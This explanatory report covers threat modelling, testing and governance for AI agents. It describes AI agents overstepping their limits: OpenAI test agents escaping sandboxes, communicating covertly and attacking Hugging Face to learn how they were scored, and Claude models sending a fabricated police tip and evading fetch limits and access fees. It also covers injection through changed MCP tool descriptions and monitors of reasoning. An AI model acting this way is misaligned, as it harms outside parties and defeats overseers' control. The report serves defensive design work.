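*ASTRIDE* comes closer to the real task. Several vision models each examine a diagram of an agent's architecture and list the threats they find. A language model, gpt-oss, combines the lists into one threat model. The developers trained the vision models on about 1,200 diagrams, which software had generated along with the threats and suggested fixes.

The published examples show a clear change after training. One model had reported only prompt injection for a sample diagram, but afterwards it also reported false information planted in the agent's context and unsafe use of tools, and suggested defences for each. These extra findings may not be correct, and the developers give little support for their claim that the system is accurate. They set aside about 200 records, a sixth of the total, for testing, but they report only sample outputs and graphs of the training error,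 not precision or recall. The error was higher on diagrams that the model hadn't trained on. They acknowledge that this is a sign of overfitting, which means that a model has partly memorised its examples.

The training data is also a problem. If the software that generated the diagrams always attached prompt injection to a box labelled "prompt processor", a model could learn to flag that label regardless of how data reaches the box. Combining several models wouldn't correct this if they had all learned it from the same examples.

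### A tool that analyses itself

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that aims to make a model's analysis more thorough by controlling its form. The tool carries out STPA, which traces losses back to unsafe commands. A language model proposes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. Ordinary code then creates four blank entries for each command, one for each way it could be unsafe, and the model has to fill in every entry or explain why it doesn't apply. The calendar agent's two commands, `update_event` and `send_email`, would get eight entries. More code checks the finished analysis for problems such as vague requirements and unverified safety standards. The tool won't produce a PDF or email the report until someone fixes the errors or records a reason for ignoring them.

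The blank entries prevent the model from skipping a question about a command, but the model can still leave a command out of the control structure, and then the analysis won't cover it. A filled entry may also lack an answer. The model DeepSeek V3 returned eight incomplete responses, which the tool recorded as "not applicable". These can be traced in the log, but someone who read only the finished table could mistake an unanswered question for a safe command.

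The number of unsafe commands the tool lists depends heavily on the model. Tetteh and colleagues ran it on an automatic emergency brake, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing system. It listed an average of 45 unsafe commands per system with GPT-4o and 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. Safety engineers didn't score either set, so the longer lists may contain more real hazards, more padding or both.

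Tetteh and colleagues then ran the tool on a description of itself and scored the output against 29 principles they had written for tools of this kind. Of these, 21 concern the content of the analysis, such as not inventing standards, and 8 concern the software around it, such as logging every call to the model. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, the output covered 18 of the 21 content principles and all 8 software principles. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, it covered 12 of the 21 and 3 of the 8.

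The test is weaker than it appears from these numbers. Software searched the output for keywords to decide whether it covered a principle, which shows that a topic came up but not that the analysis was sound. When a language model judged the same principles in a related set of runs, its judgments matched the keyword results only moderately well. The prompt also contained all 29 principles, so the models could in theory have repeated them.

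But repetition doesn't seem to explain the result. In one comparison, the GPT-4o pair covered 6 of the 8 principles about machinery when the prompt contained none of them, and only 3 when it contained them all. In an earlier run, stronger rules had appeared to improve coverage, but Tetteh and colleagues report that this result didn't replicate. When they expanded the description from 227 words to 490 without adding any components, coverage rose from 3 principles to all 8. A team comparing two models, or two versions of a design, should therefore give them descriptions of similar length and detail.

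There is better evidence that written rules improve the model's behavior. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, such as invented citations or overconfident claims, and scored each response from 0 to 2. Adding the 21 principles about content to the prompt raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85, while general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The scoring again reflects the researchers' own view of good analysis. Even so, a team that uses a model to draft its hazard analysis would probably benefit from giving it specific rules, such as requiring a measurable condition in each safety constraint.

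### Why missed threats are hard to count

A reviewer can check whether a reported threat is false by examining one claim about the design. Counting missed threats requires a complete list of the real ones, which nobody has for a new system, so every recall figure depends on some substitute for that list.

Scandariato and colleagues worked out which entries in Microsoft's catalogue applied to the newspaper system and counted the ones a team hadn't mentioned. A real threat that wasn't in the catalogue couldn't count as missed. A team that thought of one would even have lost precision, because they defined a correct threat as one that matched a catalogue entry. This probably made little difference for a newspaper site. But if a team were tested on the calendar agent with a catalogue that left out prompt injection, it could get perfect recall without noticing the most obvious attack.

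A team can estimate what it has missed by having two people review the design separately, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching, marking and releasing some and then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the reviewers find a and b threats, and m of these are on both lists, the estimated total is

N = a × b ÷ m

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 threats, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about four remain to be found.

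The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all threats are equally easy to find. Two people with the same training will tend to notice the same obvious threats and overlook the same obscure ones, which makes the estimate too low. A kind of attack that neither has heard of won't affect the estimate. Running the same language model twice has this problem in an extreme form. Pairing a person with a model, or a security engineer with a safety engineer, should give a better estimate because they are less likely to miss the same threats.

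The team could also plant flaws in a copy of the design and count how many a reviewer finds. For the calendar agent, someone might add a branch that skips the user's approval, or let `update_event` change the list of attendees. Testing a current model this way before relying on it takes little effort, and the team knows exactly what the model should find. However, finding nine of ten planted flaws only shows that the reviewer can recognise kinds of mistake the team already knew about.

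## What can a design review not know?

A design review can't determine how often each threat will happen, even if it lists every threat. An agent's tools, permissions and data flows determine what it can do, but the likelihood of each action depends on the model. A reviewer with an accurate diagram can therefore work out the worst harm the agent could cause, while working out the expected harm requires running the model.

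Expected harm is each outcome's probability times its harm, added up over all the possible outcomes of a run:

E = Σ p(a) × h(a)

The review gives the possible outcomes, a, and a rough estimate of the harm each would do, h(a). It can't give their probabilities, p(a), because those depend on the model's training and on whatever text the model reads.

### Two models in one design

Suppose a team is choosing between two models for the calendar agent's original design, in which the model writes its own emails. The figures in the table are invented, and each harm is given in dollars.

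| Outcome of one run | Harm | Probability with model A | Probability with model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | $0 | 97.899% | 92.9% |
| The agent moves the wrong meeting | $50 | 2% | 5% |
| A colleague gets an email about a private appointment | $2,000 | 0.1% | 2% |
| An outsider gets the whole calendar | $50,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% |

The expected harm per run is then:

- Model A: (0.02 × 50) + (0.001 × 2,000) + (0.00001 × 50,000) = $3.50
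- Model B: (0.05 × 50) + (0.02 × 2,000) + (0.001 × 50,000) = $92.50

The two agents have identical diagrams and the same worst case, but one does 26 times as much harm on average. From the diagram alone, a reviewer could say only that the expected harm is between zero and $50,000 per run. A short test might not help much either, because more than half of model B's expected harm comes from an outcome that happens once in 1,000 runs. A team that tried 100 runs would have only about a 10% chance of seeing it.

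If the team uses a fixed email template and lets `update_event` change only times, the last two rows no longer apply, and the expected harm falls to $1.00 with model A and $2.50 with model B. Model B is still worse, but choosing it by mistake adds $1.50 of expected harm per run instead of $89, so the team needs to know less about its model when the design is tighter.

An instruction in the system prompt, such as "never email private details", can make what a row describes much less likely, but the row stays in the table. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI models' tendency to compromise computer infrastructure could drop more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and harness, which is the software around the model. Some of that drop may have come from the harness restricting what the models could do. A 100-fold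 reduction is valuable, but a team that runs the agent a million times will still want to know what the remaining cases could do.

### When the reachable set changes after the review

The worst-case bound holds only while the list of reachable actions is right, and several ordinary events can make it wrong.

In 2025, Invariant Labs warned that an MCP server can change a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. The model reads the description as text, so whoever runs the server can use it to give the model instructions. For example, the calendar team might add another company's room-booking tool, which takes a time and returns the free rooms. A month later, the company could add a sentence to the description telling the model to include the day's events in every request. The diagram would already have an arrow from the model to that tool, but the reviewers would have assumed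 that it carried only a time.

The team could store the approved description and refuse to load the tool if the text changes. That wouldn't detect a server that kept its description but changed what the tool did. It would be safer to call the tool through ordinary code that accepts only a date and a meeting length, because this limits what the server can receive, however it changes.

Workflows can change too. Xavier and colleagues point out that some agent frameworks let a program add agents or alter the permitted transitions during a run. A workflow that passed the human gate check could therefore later have a path around the gate. Their two remedies are to forbid such changes or to repeat the check after each one. Repeating it takes a fraction of a second, but the team also has to decide in advance what an agent should do if its workflow fails the check halfway through a task.

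Meta's Rule of Two counts an agent's properties within a single session, so the count can be wrong for an agent that keeps notes between sessions. Suppose that on Monday the agent reads the user's private events and saves a note about a medical appointment. On Tuesday it has no access to private events, but it reads a stranger's invitation and can send email. It appears to have only two of the three properties, but the note supplies the third. A reviewer has to consider everything the memory could ever contain, even though it is usually empty at the time of the review.

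Updating the model changes how likely an agent is to take each action, sometimes for the worse, even though the design diagram stays the same. OpenAI reviewed a training run for one of its research models and found that agents communicated with each other without permission more often as training went on. An update can also expand the set of actions an agent can reach. If a boundary has held only because no model was skilled enough to break it, a better model may get past it with no change to the design.

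### OpenAI's isolated agents

This last problem became serious in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had six days on site and left much of the analysis to AI agents that its staff describe as often unreliable, so some of the finer details are uncertain.

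The designers had assumed that the sandboxes separated the agents from each other and from the internet, and OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandboxes. But the agents shared an internal service for installing software packages, and that service could connect to the internet. The agents used it to leave notes for one another, and they exploited previously unknown flaws in it to get online.

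A reviewer could probably have foreseen the communication. METR believes that the service's makers did not design it to keep users' activity separate, and that agents could post messages with only the permissions they needed to install packages. A reviewer who drew the service as a data store that every agent could read and write would have had reason to doubt that the agents were isolated. This is easier to see in hindsight, because a large research system has many shared services and most cause no trouble.

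Nobody could have listed the unknown flaws in advance, but a reviewer could have asked what the agents would be able to reach, including the internet, if they took over the package service. OpenAI has since built network controls meant to prevent agents from getting out by compromising a single service. A reviewer could also have asked which monitors covered the test. OpenAI's software for checking models' written reasoning for signs of trouble wasn't running on these evaluations. OpenAI thinks the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

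It was much harder to predict how and why the agents would use the connection, and no diagram of the sandbox would have suggested it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. Hundreds of agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

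A design review could have foreseen one cause only in part. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. A reviewer could have asked what an agent should do when its task is impossible, and required some way for it to stop and report the problem. But OpenAI had to run the agents to learn that, without this option, they would attack another company.

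The company had some warning. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, one of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know what it meant. By then the assumption of isolation was false, and the evidence was in how the running agents behaved, not in the design.

### Claude on real websites

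The unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed in October were much less serious, but some were easier to foresee. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Given a page about an unsolved murder, it sent the Philadelphia police a tip it had made up. The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

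The designers had relied on a list of prohibitions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive. They didn't rule out submitting forms in general. A reviewer could have found that gap by noticing that the agent could submit forms and would visit pages nobody had chosen, so it could submit almost any form on the open web. The worst case is also very hard to bound, because submitting a form might mean signing up for a newsletter or reporting a crime.

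Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes three other kinds of action. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish the task as given.

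Given the limits on the fetching tool, a reviewer could ask whether some outside service would do for the agent what its own tool blocks. For the server, the reviewer would have needed only to notice that an agent with web access can send requests to badly protected computers too. But the reviewer couldn't estimate from either point how often a model would try such things.

Anthropic's report doesn't settle that either. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report leaves out the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs affected. The cases prove that the actions were reachable, but a good design review could have established that without them.

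The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 35%. The designers knew that the model could reach the internet, but they had to run the test to find out how often it would misuse that access.

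After the October cases, Anthropic made those actions impossible by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its new monitoring worked. It also began changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely, but unlike the internet cutoff, that change would not show up in a diagram.

### A correct design with the wrong setting

The design on paper was not the problem in four earlier incidents, when Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests that one outside partner had built for Anthropic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*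 (2026) traces the connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner.

The plans described an isolated test, so a reviewer might reasonably have approved it. At most, the reviewer could have noticed how much depended on one setting and required proof that it was correct. For example, the test software could try to contact an outside address before every run and not start if it got an answer.

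Such mistakes don't seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company later searched recent evaluations of unreleased models and found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used. None led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

### Does worst-case design avoid the problem?

A team can rely on design review without predicting the model's behaviour if it can tolerate every outcome the agent can reach. The fixed calendar program and systems such as CaMeL are based on this reasoning. A team that accepts a worst case of $50 per run, for example, could use model A or model B without measuring either. It also wouldn't have to test every model update, as long as the agent's boundaries didn't depend on the model's lack of skill.

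OpenAI's evaluation shows what happens when the list of reachable outcomes is wrong. In effect, OpenAI was relying on a worst-case argument. It ran the models with reduced safeguards to measure their full abilities, and expected the sandbox to contain whatever they did. *An AI Security Facepalm*, a comment from the research and advisory firm Forrester, criticises the company for treating the sandbox boundary as reliable while pushing models to defeat obstacles. A team that relies on containment should therefore ask what would happen if one boundary failed, and add a second if that outcome would be unacceptable.

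For many useful agents, the worst reachable outcome is intolerable even when every boundary holds. An agent that maintains a company's database may need permission to delete records, and at worst it deletes the wrong ones. Backups and approval steps can reduce the damage but not eliminate it. The company might accept the remaining risk at one chance in ten million and refuse it at one in a hundred. The worst case is the same at both probabilities, so worst-case reasoning can't help the company decide.

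Small harms also add up. If the calendar agent handles 1,000 clashes a day across a large company, a limit of $50 per run allows up to $50,000 of harm a day. With the invented probabilities, the expected harm would be $1,000 a day for model A and $2,500 for model B. The team could lower the maximum by capping the number of meetings the agent may move each day, but on a busy day the cap would also stop useful work. Knowing how often the agent makes mistakes would help the team choose a sensible cap.

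### Why teams simulate groups of agents

Reid and colleagues call simulation "the workhorse of pre-deployment testing" for multi-agent systems. In a simulation, real agents act in an artificial environment that responds to what they do. The agents run with the models, prompts, memory and controls that the team plans to deploy, so a diagram isn't enough to run a simulation. But the team can start before it has built the real tools by using simple stand-ins that return made-up data.

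Testing each agent with single prompts wouldn't be a good substitute for a simulation, because an agent's behaviour depends on what has happened so far. The retailer's inventory agent, for example, split its orders only in response to the cash-flow agent's approval rule. In a simulation, the team can also add more agents, cut a communication link or insert a faulty agent, and see whether the other agents still work properly.

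Reid and colleagues use five kinds of validity from earlier research on measurement to judge how far to trust the test results. Each kind can be put as a question about the test, and the right-hand column applies these questions to the retailer.

| Validity | Question | For the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | Do the simulated months include late deliveries and sudden surges in demand? |
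| Criterion | Do its results match a known standard or real outcomes? | Do versions that do well in simulation also have fewer stock problems in a pilot? |
| Construct | Does it measure what the team cares about? | If both agents meet their targets, is the retailer better off? |
| External | Do its results hold in other settings? | Would the agents behave the same way with real suppliers, who might complain or change their terms? |
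| Consequential | What happens if people act on the results and they are wrong? | How much unwanted stock could the agents buy before anyone noticed? |

This retailer would have failed the construct question, because a simulation that recorded only whether the two agents met their targets would have shown success.

The external question is the hardest to answer. A short simulation can miss behaviour that takes time to develop, such as the inventory agent's $9,999 orders. Making the simulation more realistic doesn't always help, because a more complex simulation may resemble real companies in general but be harder to match to this particular one.

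### The safety factor and rare failures

Reid and colleagues suggest allowing for these weaknesses with a safety factor, as engineers do for bridges. If a failure occurs at rate p in simulation, the team multiplies by a factor n and plans for a rate of

p × n

Suppose the inventory agent splits its orders in 4 of 200 simulated months, so p is 2%. With a factor n of 5, the team would plan for 10%. The factor should be small for a well-validated simulation of a restricted environment and larger for a model of a complicated one. Reid and colleagues give no formula for choosing n, so each team has to use its judgement, and two careful teams could easily pick 3 and 10.

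The rule doesn't work for failures that the simulation never produces, because if p is 0, p × n is 0 for any n. A team can do somewhat better by using the highest rate that fits the results. If 300 independent runs produce no failures, the true rate in simulation could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level, and a factor of 5 raises that to 5%.

But a 5% ceiling offers little reassurance if the failure would be a disaster. If a failure happens once in 10,000 runs, the team has about a 3% chance of seeing it in 300 runs and would need roughly 30,000 runs for a 95% chance. An agent that did 1,000 jobs a day would produce that failure about every ten days.

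Reid and colleagues recommend provoking rare failures, for example by giving agents contradictory goals or disabling a tool, instead of repeating tests under normal conditions until a failure appears. This finds more failures but doesn't show how often they will occur. A team might learn that its agents fail half the time when a supplier's system goes down during a sale, and still have to estimate how often such outages will happen.

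The results also apply only to the version the team tested. Reid and colleagues warn that a team that changes the prompt wording or adds a tool is effectively "testing a different agent". They suggest rewording the prompts without changing their meaning and rerunning the simulation. If the agents then behave quite differently, the first results probably depended on arbitrary details.

### When has a team tested enough?

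Testing a single agent has some of the same problems. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury explain in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) that the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next, even if the agent hasn't changed. Several different answers may also be acceptable, so a team has to judge a range of results instead of comparing one output with a single correct answer.

A test can also miss a failure if it checks only the final answer. Huo and colleagues want testers to examine the trajectory, the record of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results. If the calendar agent moved the right meeting and sent a correct email, but also tried to invite an outsider and got an error, it would pass a test that checked only the final calendar.

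There is no widely accepted standard for how much testing is enough. Conventional measures, such as the share of code lines that tests run, don't cover the paths an agent takes through its tools. Teams set their own criteria and often give security little attention. In the open-source agent projects that Huo and colleagues cite, only about 7 to 8% of tests dealt with security, performance, privacy or similar requirements.

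Reid and colleagues recommend moving to deployment in stages, so that early mistakes do little damage. A team starts with simplified scenarios, then tests the agents in a realistic sandbox, then runs a small pilot with extra human supervision, and only then deploys the system fully, with monitoring. If the results of one stage contradict those of the stage before, the team finds out why before continuing. The pilot's results need careful interpretation, because the extra supervision may hide problems that appear once supervision is reduced.

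This order makes sense only if the early stages are contained. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and the false murder tip also came from a test. A team should therefore review its test environment as carefully as the product, starting with what the agent could reach if the sandbox failed. For the calendar agent, that could mean filling the test calendar with invented people and using an email tool that can only write messages to a file.

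## How is design review made binding and kept current?

Even if a reviewer discovers that `update_event` lets an outsider into private events, the team can still launch the agent unchanged. Organisations try to prevent this with a risk register, which lists the risks, the chosen controls and the people responsible. The register makes a review binding only if an unresolved entry can stop the launch, and it stays current only if changes to the agent reopen the affected entries.

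### The ARC framework

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes a register for agents called the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency. They wanted a method that one central team could apply to many projects and thought methods such as MAESTRO were too complex for developers without security training.

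In ARC, every risk has one of three sources:

- Components are the parts of a single agent: its model, tools, instructions and memory.
- Design is how the system fits together, including the links between agents, their access rights and the monitoring.
- Capabilities are what the agent can do on its own, such as running code, searching the internet or making payments.

Khoo and colleagues regard the focus on capabilities as their main innovation. Rules for individual tools go out of date quickly. They also fit badly, because several search tools give an agent the same capability, while GitHub's MCP server alone gives it many different ones.

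Each risk also has one of three failure modes: agent failure, where the agent performs badly or pursues the wrong aim; external manipulation, where an attacker tricks the agent; or a tool or resource malfunction. The risk must lead to at least one of nine kinds of hazard, such as exposed data or false information. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that research or real incidents support. This keeps the register short but leaves out any attack that nobody has published yet.

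A team considers the first 18 risks in the draft register, which concern components and design, for every agent. The other risks depend on the agent's capabilities, so an agent that can do more has a longer list. The team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and must address those that reach the company's thresholds on both. In one invented example, a research agent starts with 38 risks. With thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, the team must address 10 of them, which require 17 controls.

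Requiring both scores would drop a risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2 from this list, even though it could be the worst thing the agent can do. The likelihood is also mostly a guess at the design stage. A company could avoid the problem by ignoring the likelihood threshold for irreversible harm.

ARC has three levels of control. Level 0 controls are compulsory, teams should adopt level 1 controls or adapt them sensibly, and level 2 controls are for high-risk systems. The team then judges the residual risk that remains with the controls in place, and adds more measures if that risk is unacceptable.

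Khoo and colleagues mention two common sources of residual risk. One is a weak control, such as a filter trained on old attacks that misses new ones, and the other is a combination of capabilities. Combinations probably deserve more prominence, since one caused the GitHub leak. A team using ARC could add a line for each dangerous path it finds in its tool graph.

### One line for the calendar agent

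Here is one line of a register for the calendar agent's original design, turned on its side. The scores and control levels are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | RISK-015, overly permissive roles and permissions: a hostile invitation makes the agent add an outsider to a private event |
| Source | Design (roles and access controls) |
| Failure mode | External manipulation |
| Hazard | Exposure of private data |
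| Impact | 4, because the outsider can read the event and nobody can undo that |
| Likelihood | 4, because anyone can send an invitation |
| Controls | Level 0: `update_event` accepts only start and end times. Level 1: a log records every call |
| Residual risk | The agent can still move the wrong event |
| Owner | The calendar product's manager, who can delay the launch |
| Condition for approval | A tester calls `update_event` with a new attendee, and the software refuses |

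ARC's draft register has no columns for an owner or a condition for approval, so the last two rows are additions. The condition describes something a tester can try, which makes it much stronger than "the system prompt tells the agent not to add attendees".

The line covers only one route out. The email route needs a line of its own, with the fixed template as its control.

Khoo and colleagues want developers to declare their system's capabilities, risks and controls on simple forms, which a central governance team then checks. The separate check is useful because the product's manager has an incentive to approve the launch. The central team can refuse the launch if the system fails the test, while the manager remains responsible for the residual risk.

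### Who owns a risk between two parts?

Neither the owner of `update_event` nor the owner of `send_email` would be responsible for the leak of the medical appointment, because both tools worked correctly. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) recommends naming owners for three things that teams tend to leave out: the agreed behaviour of each tool, the chain of actions across tools, and the boundary where one team's output becomes another team's input.

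Suppose the facilities team has software that books rooms according to the calendar. If the agent wrongly moves twenty meetings and its developers go back to the previous version, the old room bookings will already be gone, and the developers may not know that the booking software exists. Someone has to be responsible for repairing these downstream effects.

Disputes about who is responsible for an AI system's output have already reached the courts. Iyer cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

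Iyer also scored three modeled teams on how well they could detect, contain and escalate a set of failures. One team builds conventional software, one adds some AI, and one builds agents. The agent team had poor coverage of five failures, and the other two had no such gaps. Assigning named owners to the three neglected areas closed all five gaps.

Iyer argues this but does not measure it. The argument assumes that agent teams lack those owners, and Iyer acknowledges that the main result depends on this assumption. Three engineering managers recognised nearly all the failures and team types, which suggests that the assumption is plausible but doesn't show how common the problem is.

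### When one agent fails its tests

An agent may pass its own review and still depend on another agent that has failed. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, July 2026) proposes a way for banks to handle this. Banks already keep inventories of the models they use, with each model's risk level and test results. The proposal is to turn the inventory into a graph, with an arrow from one agent to another if the second uses the first one's output or calls it as a tool.

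Software first runs every agent's tests. It then blocks any agent that has a failed agent somewhere upstream, however many steps away. In symbols, it blocks an agent v that passed its own tests if

A(v) ∩ F ≠ ∅

where A(v) is the set of all agents upstream of v and F is the set of agents that failed. The inventory also controls permission to run, so an agent without a valid entry can't operate even if someone has installed it. This makes approval binding in practice, because nobody can launch first and finish the paperwork later.

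Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated 17 agents at an imaginary bank and made the one that carries out trades fail its tests. The software blocked six others and cleared ten. One chain ran from the trading agent to an agent that monitors position limits, then to one that sends alerts about breached limits, and then to one that formats reports. The software blocked the report formatter even though its other data source had passed.

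The software also gives each agent a severity score, which helps staff decide what to look at first. It adds 15 points for each failed agent upstream and 5 for each blocked one. The formatter had a basic score of 4.8, one failed agent upstream and two blocked ones, so its total was

4.8 + (1 × 15) + (2 × 5) = 29.8

The simulation used made-up data, and the number of blocked agents follows directly from the rule. It therefore shows that the program works as designed, but not that banks would be safer.

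The rule can also disable safeguards. When the trading agent in the example failed, the software switched off the agents that watch for breached limits, at a time when a bank might need their warnings most. Before applying the rule, a team should decide what replaces each blocked agent, such as a person who checks the limits by hand.

The graph can miss dependencies too, because it relies on developers to declare them. For example, the calendar agent might write a wrong time into an event that a travel agent later reads. Unless someone has recorded this connection through the calendar, a failure of the calendar agent won't block the travel agent. The data flow diagram from the design review is a good place to look for such links.

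The amount of testing depends on a separate risk score:

R = 0.6 × I × A + 0.4 × T

I is the possible impact from 1 to 10, A is the agent's autonomy from 1 to 5, and T is a score for its tools, capped at 20. A tool that only reads internal data adds 0.5 to T, one that makes reversible changes adds 2.5, and one that makes irreversible changes adds 5. If sending email counts as irreversible, the calendar agent's T is 0.5 + 2.5 + 5 = 8. With an impact of 5 and an autonomy of 3, its score is

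0.6 × 5 × 3 + 0.4 × 8 = 12.2

Any agent that scores below 15.2 falls into the lowest tier, which requires only checks on the distribution of outputs. The top tier requires prompt-injection tests, so the calendar agent could skip the test it needs most. The formula adds up tools one by one and doesn't account for what they can do together. A bank that used the formula would do well to require injection tests for any agent with the lethal trifecta, whatever its score.

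### What public bodies ask for

Most official documents on agents are recommendations. The most detailed one for design teams is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and Britain issued jointly on 1 May 2026. The companion report on agents to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), provides a comparison across countries.

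| Document | What it covers at the design stage | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Anticipating threats, minimum permissions, a separate identity for each agent, fixed limits on its plans, points where a person must approve | No |
| Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | Giving each agent as few tools as possible, and enforcing the limit through authentication and authorisation | No |
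| 2026 Singapore Consensus, companion report | Minimum permissions, agents that people can identify, records that people can audit | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Managing the risks of high-risk systems, including through their design | Yes, but it doesn't apply yet |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Four general functions (govern, map, measure and manage) for any AI system | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's policies, objectives and continual improvement for AI | Only for organisations that adopt it or accept it in a contract |

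The six agencies give a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, not just its user's, as an example of excessive permissions. They recommend threat modelling when an organisation plans to deploy an agent, and suggest STPA, the safety method that starts by identifying the losses to prevent. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On a strict reading, this excludes a calendar agent that sees medical appointments, although rescheduling meetings sounds like an ideal routine job for an agent.

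Bengio and colleagues found wide agreement on least privilege, with similar advice from bodies in Singapore, the US and China. But they note that it is "not yet an enforceable regulation". They call their findings exploratory because governments and companies are still working out how to manage agents.

The EU comes closest to making design review a legal duty, but it recently postponed the relevant rules. According to the National Law Review, an amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. They cover AI in areas such as employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The rules for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA. The Act also takes full effect in 2028 according to the October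 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

An agent that only moves meetings is probably not high-risk under the Act. If the company also used it to assess employees' attendance, the employment category might apply. The owner should therefore record what the agent is for as well as what it can do, because a new use can bring new legal duties even if the code doesn't change.

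NIST, the US standards agency, has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Bengio and colleagues report that its work on agents' use of tools suggests finer levels of trust, depending on how a team sets up the agent. NIST's general framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are less useful for a particular design because, as Iyer points out, they don't specify who on an engineering team owns a risk or has the authority to reverse a change.

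For now, a company that wants binding reviews mostly has to enforce them itself, and the simplest way is to withhold access from agents that haven't been approved. The six agencies recommend keeping a trusted registry of agents and having systems refuse any agent that isn't in it. If the calendar service gives the agent an account only after the central team has approved the register, the team building the agent can't skip the review by mistake.

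### Is review before coding too slow?

AI agents now write much of the code that security teams have to protect. In *The Agentic SDLC* (short for "software development lifecycle"), Jet Anderson (2026) of the American insurer GEICO argues that this makes the traditional order of work unsustainable, because a coding agent can revise a program hundreds of times a day, while a manual review depends on meetings, spreadsheets and a few busy specialists. The version they are reviewing may be replaced before they finish.

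Anderson would stop requiring manual threat modelling before coding starts and would abolish separate human reviews of standard architectures. But Anderson considers threat modelling itself more necessary than before. A human developer often knows which systems to trust without writing it down, while a coding agent has to be told.

In support, Anderson cites a study in which critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds of AI revisions without security checks. This is a good reason to scan code more often, but a weaker reason to review designs more often, because code can change without the design changing. A coding agent could rewrite `send_email` a hundred times in a day without changing the calendar agent's three tools or its data flows.

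When the design does change, the team rarely has to start the review again. Suppose the team adds a tool for reading attendees' email replies. The STRIDE review grows from 41 checks to 44, but only the three checks on the new data flow and the six on the agent itself need attention. The four tools now form 4 × 3 = 12 ordered pairs, six of them new. A reviewer could cover these nine checks and six pairs in an afternoon.

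The objection is stronger when coding agents make design decisions. An agent that can't get a feature to work might add a software package, connect to another MCP server or request wider access, and the people in charge might not notice. A review done before coding can't cover those choices. The team needs to restrict what the coding agent may change, or automatically compare its changes with the approved design.

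Anderson prefers to have software check the architecture against the threat model at each proposed code change, and block the change if the two no longer match. People would still approve releases, exceptions and the security architecture. Risky changes would still have to pass a check before going ahead, so the proposal mainly changes who does the routine checking and how often.

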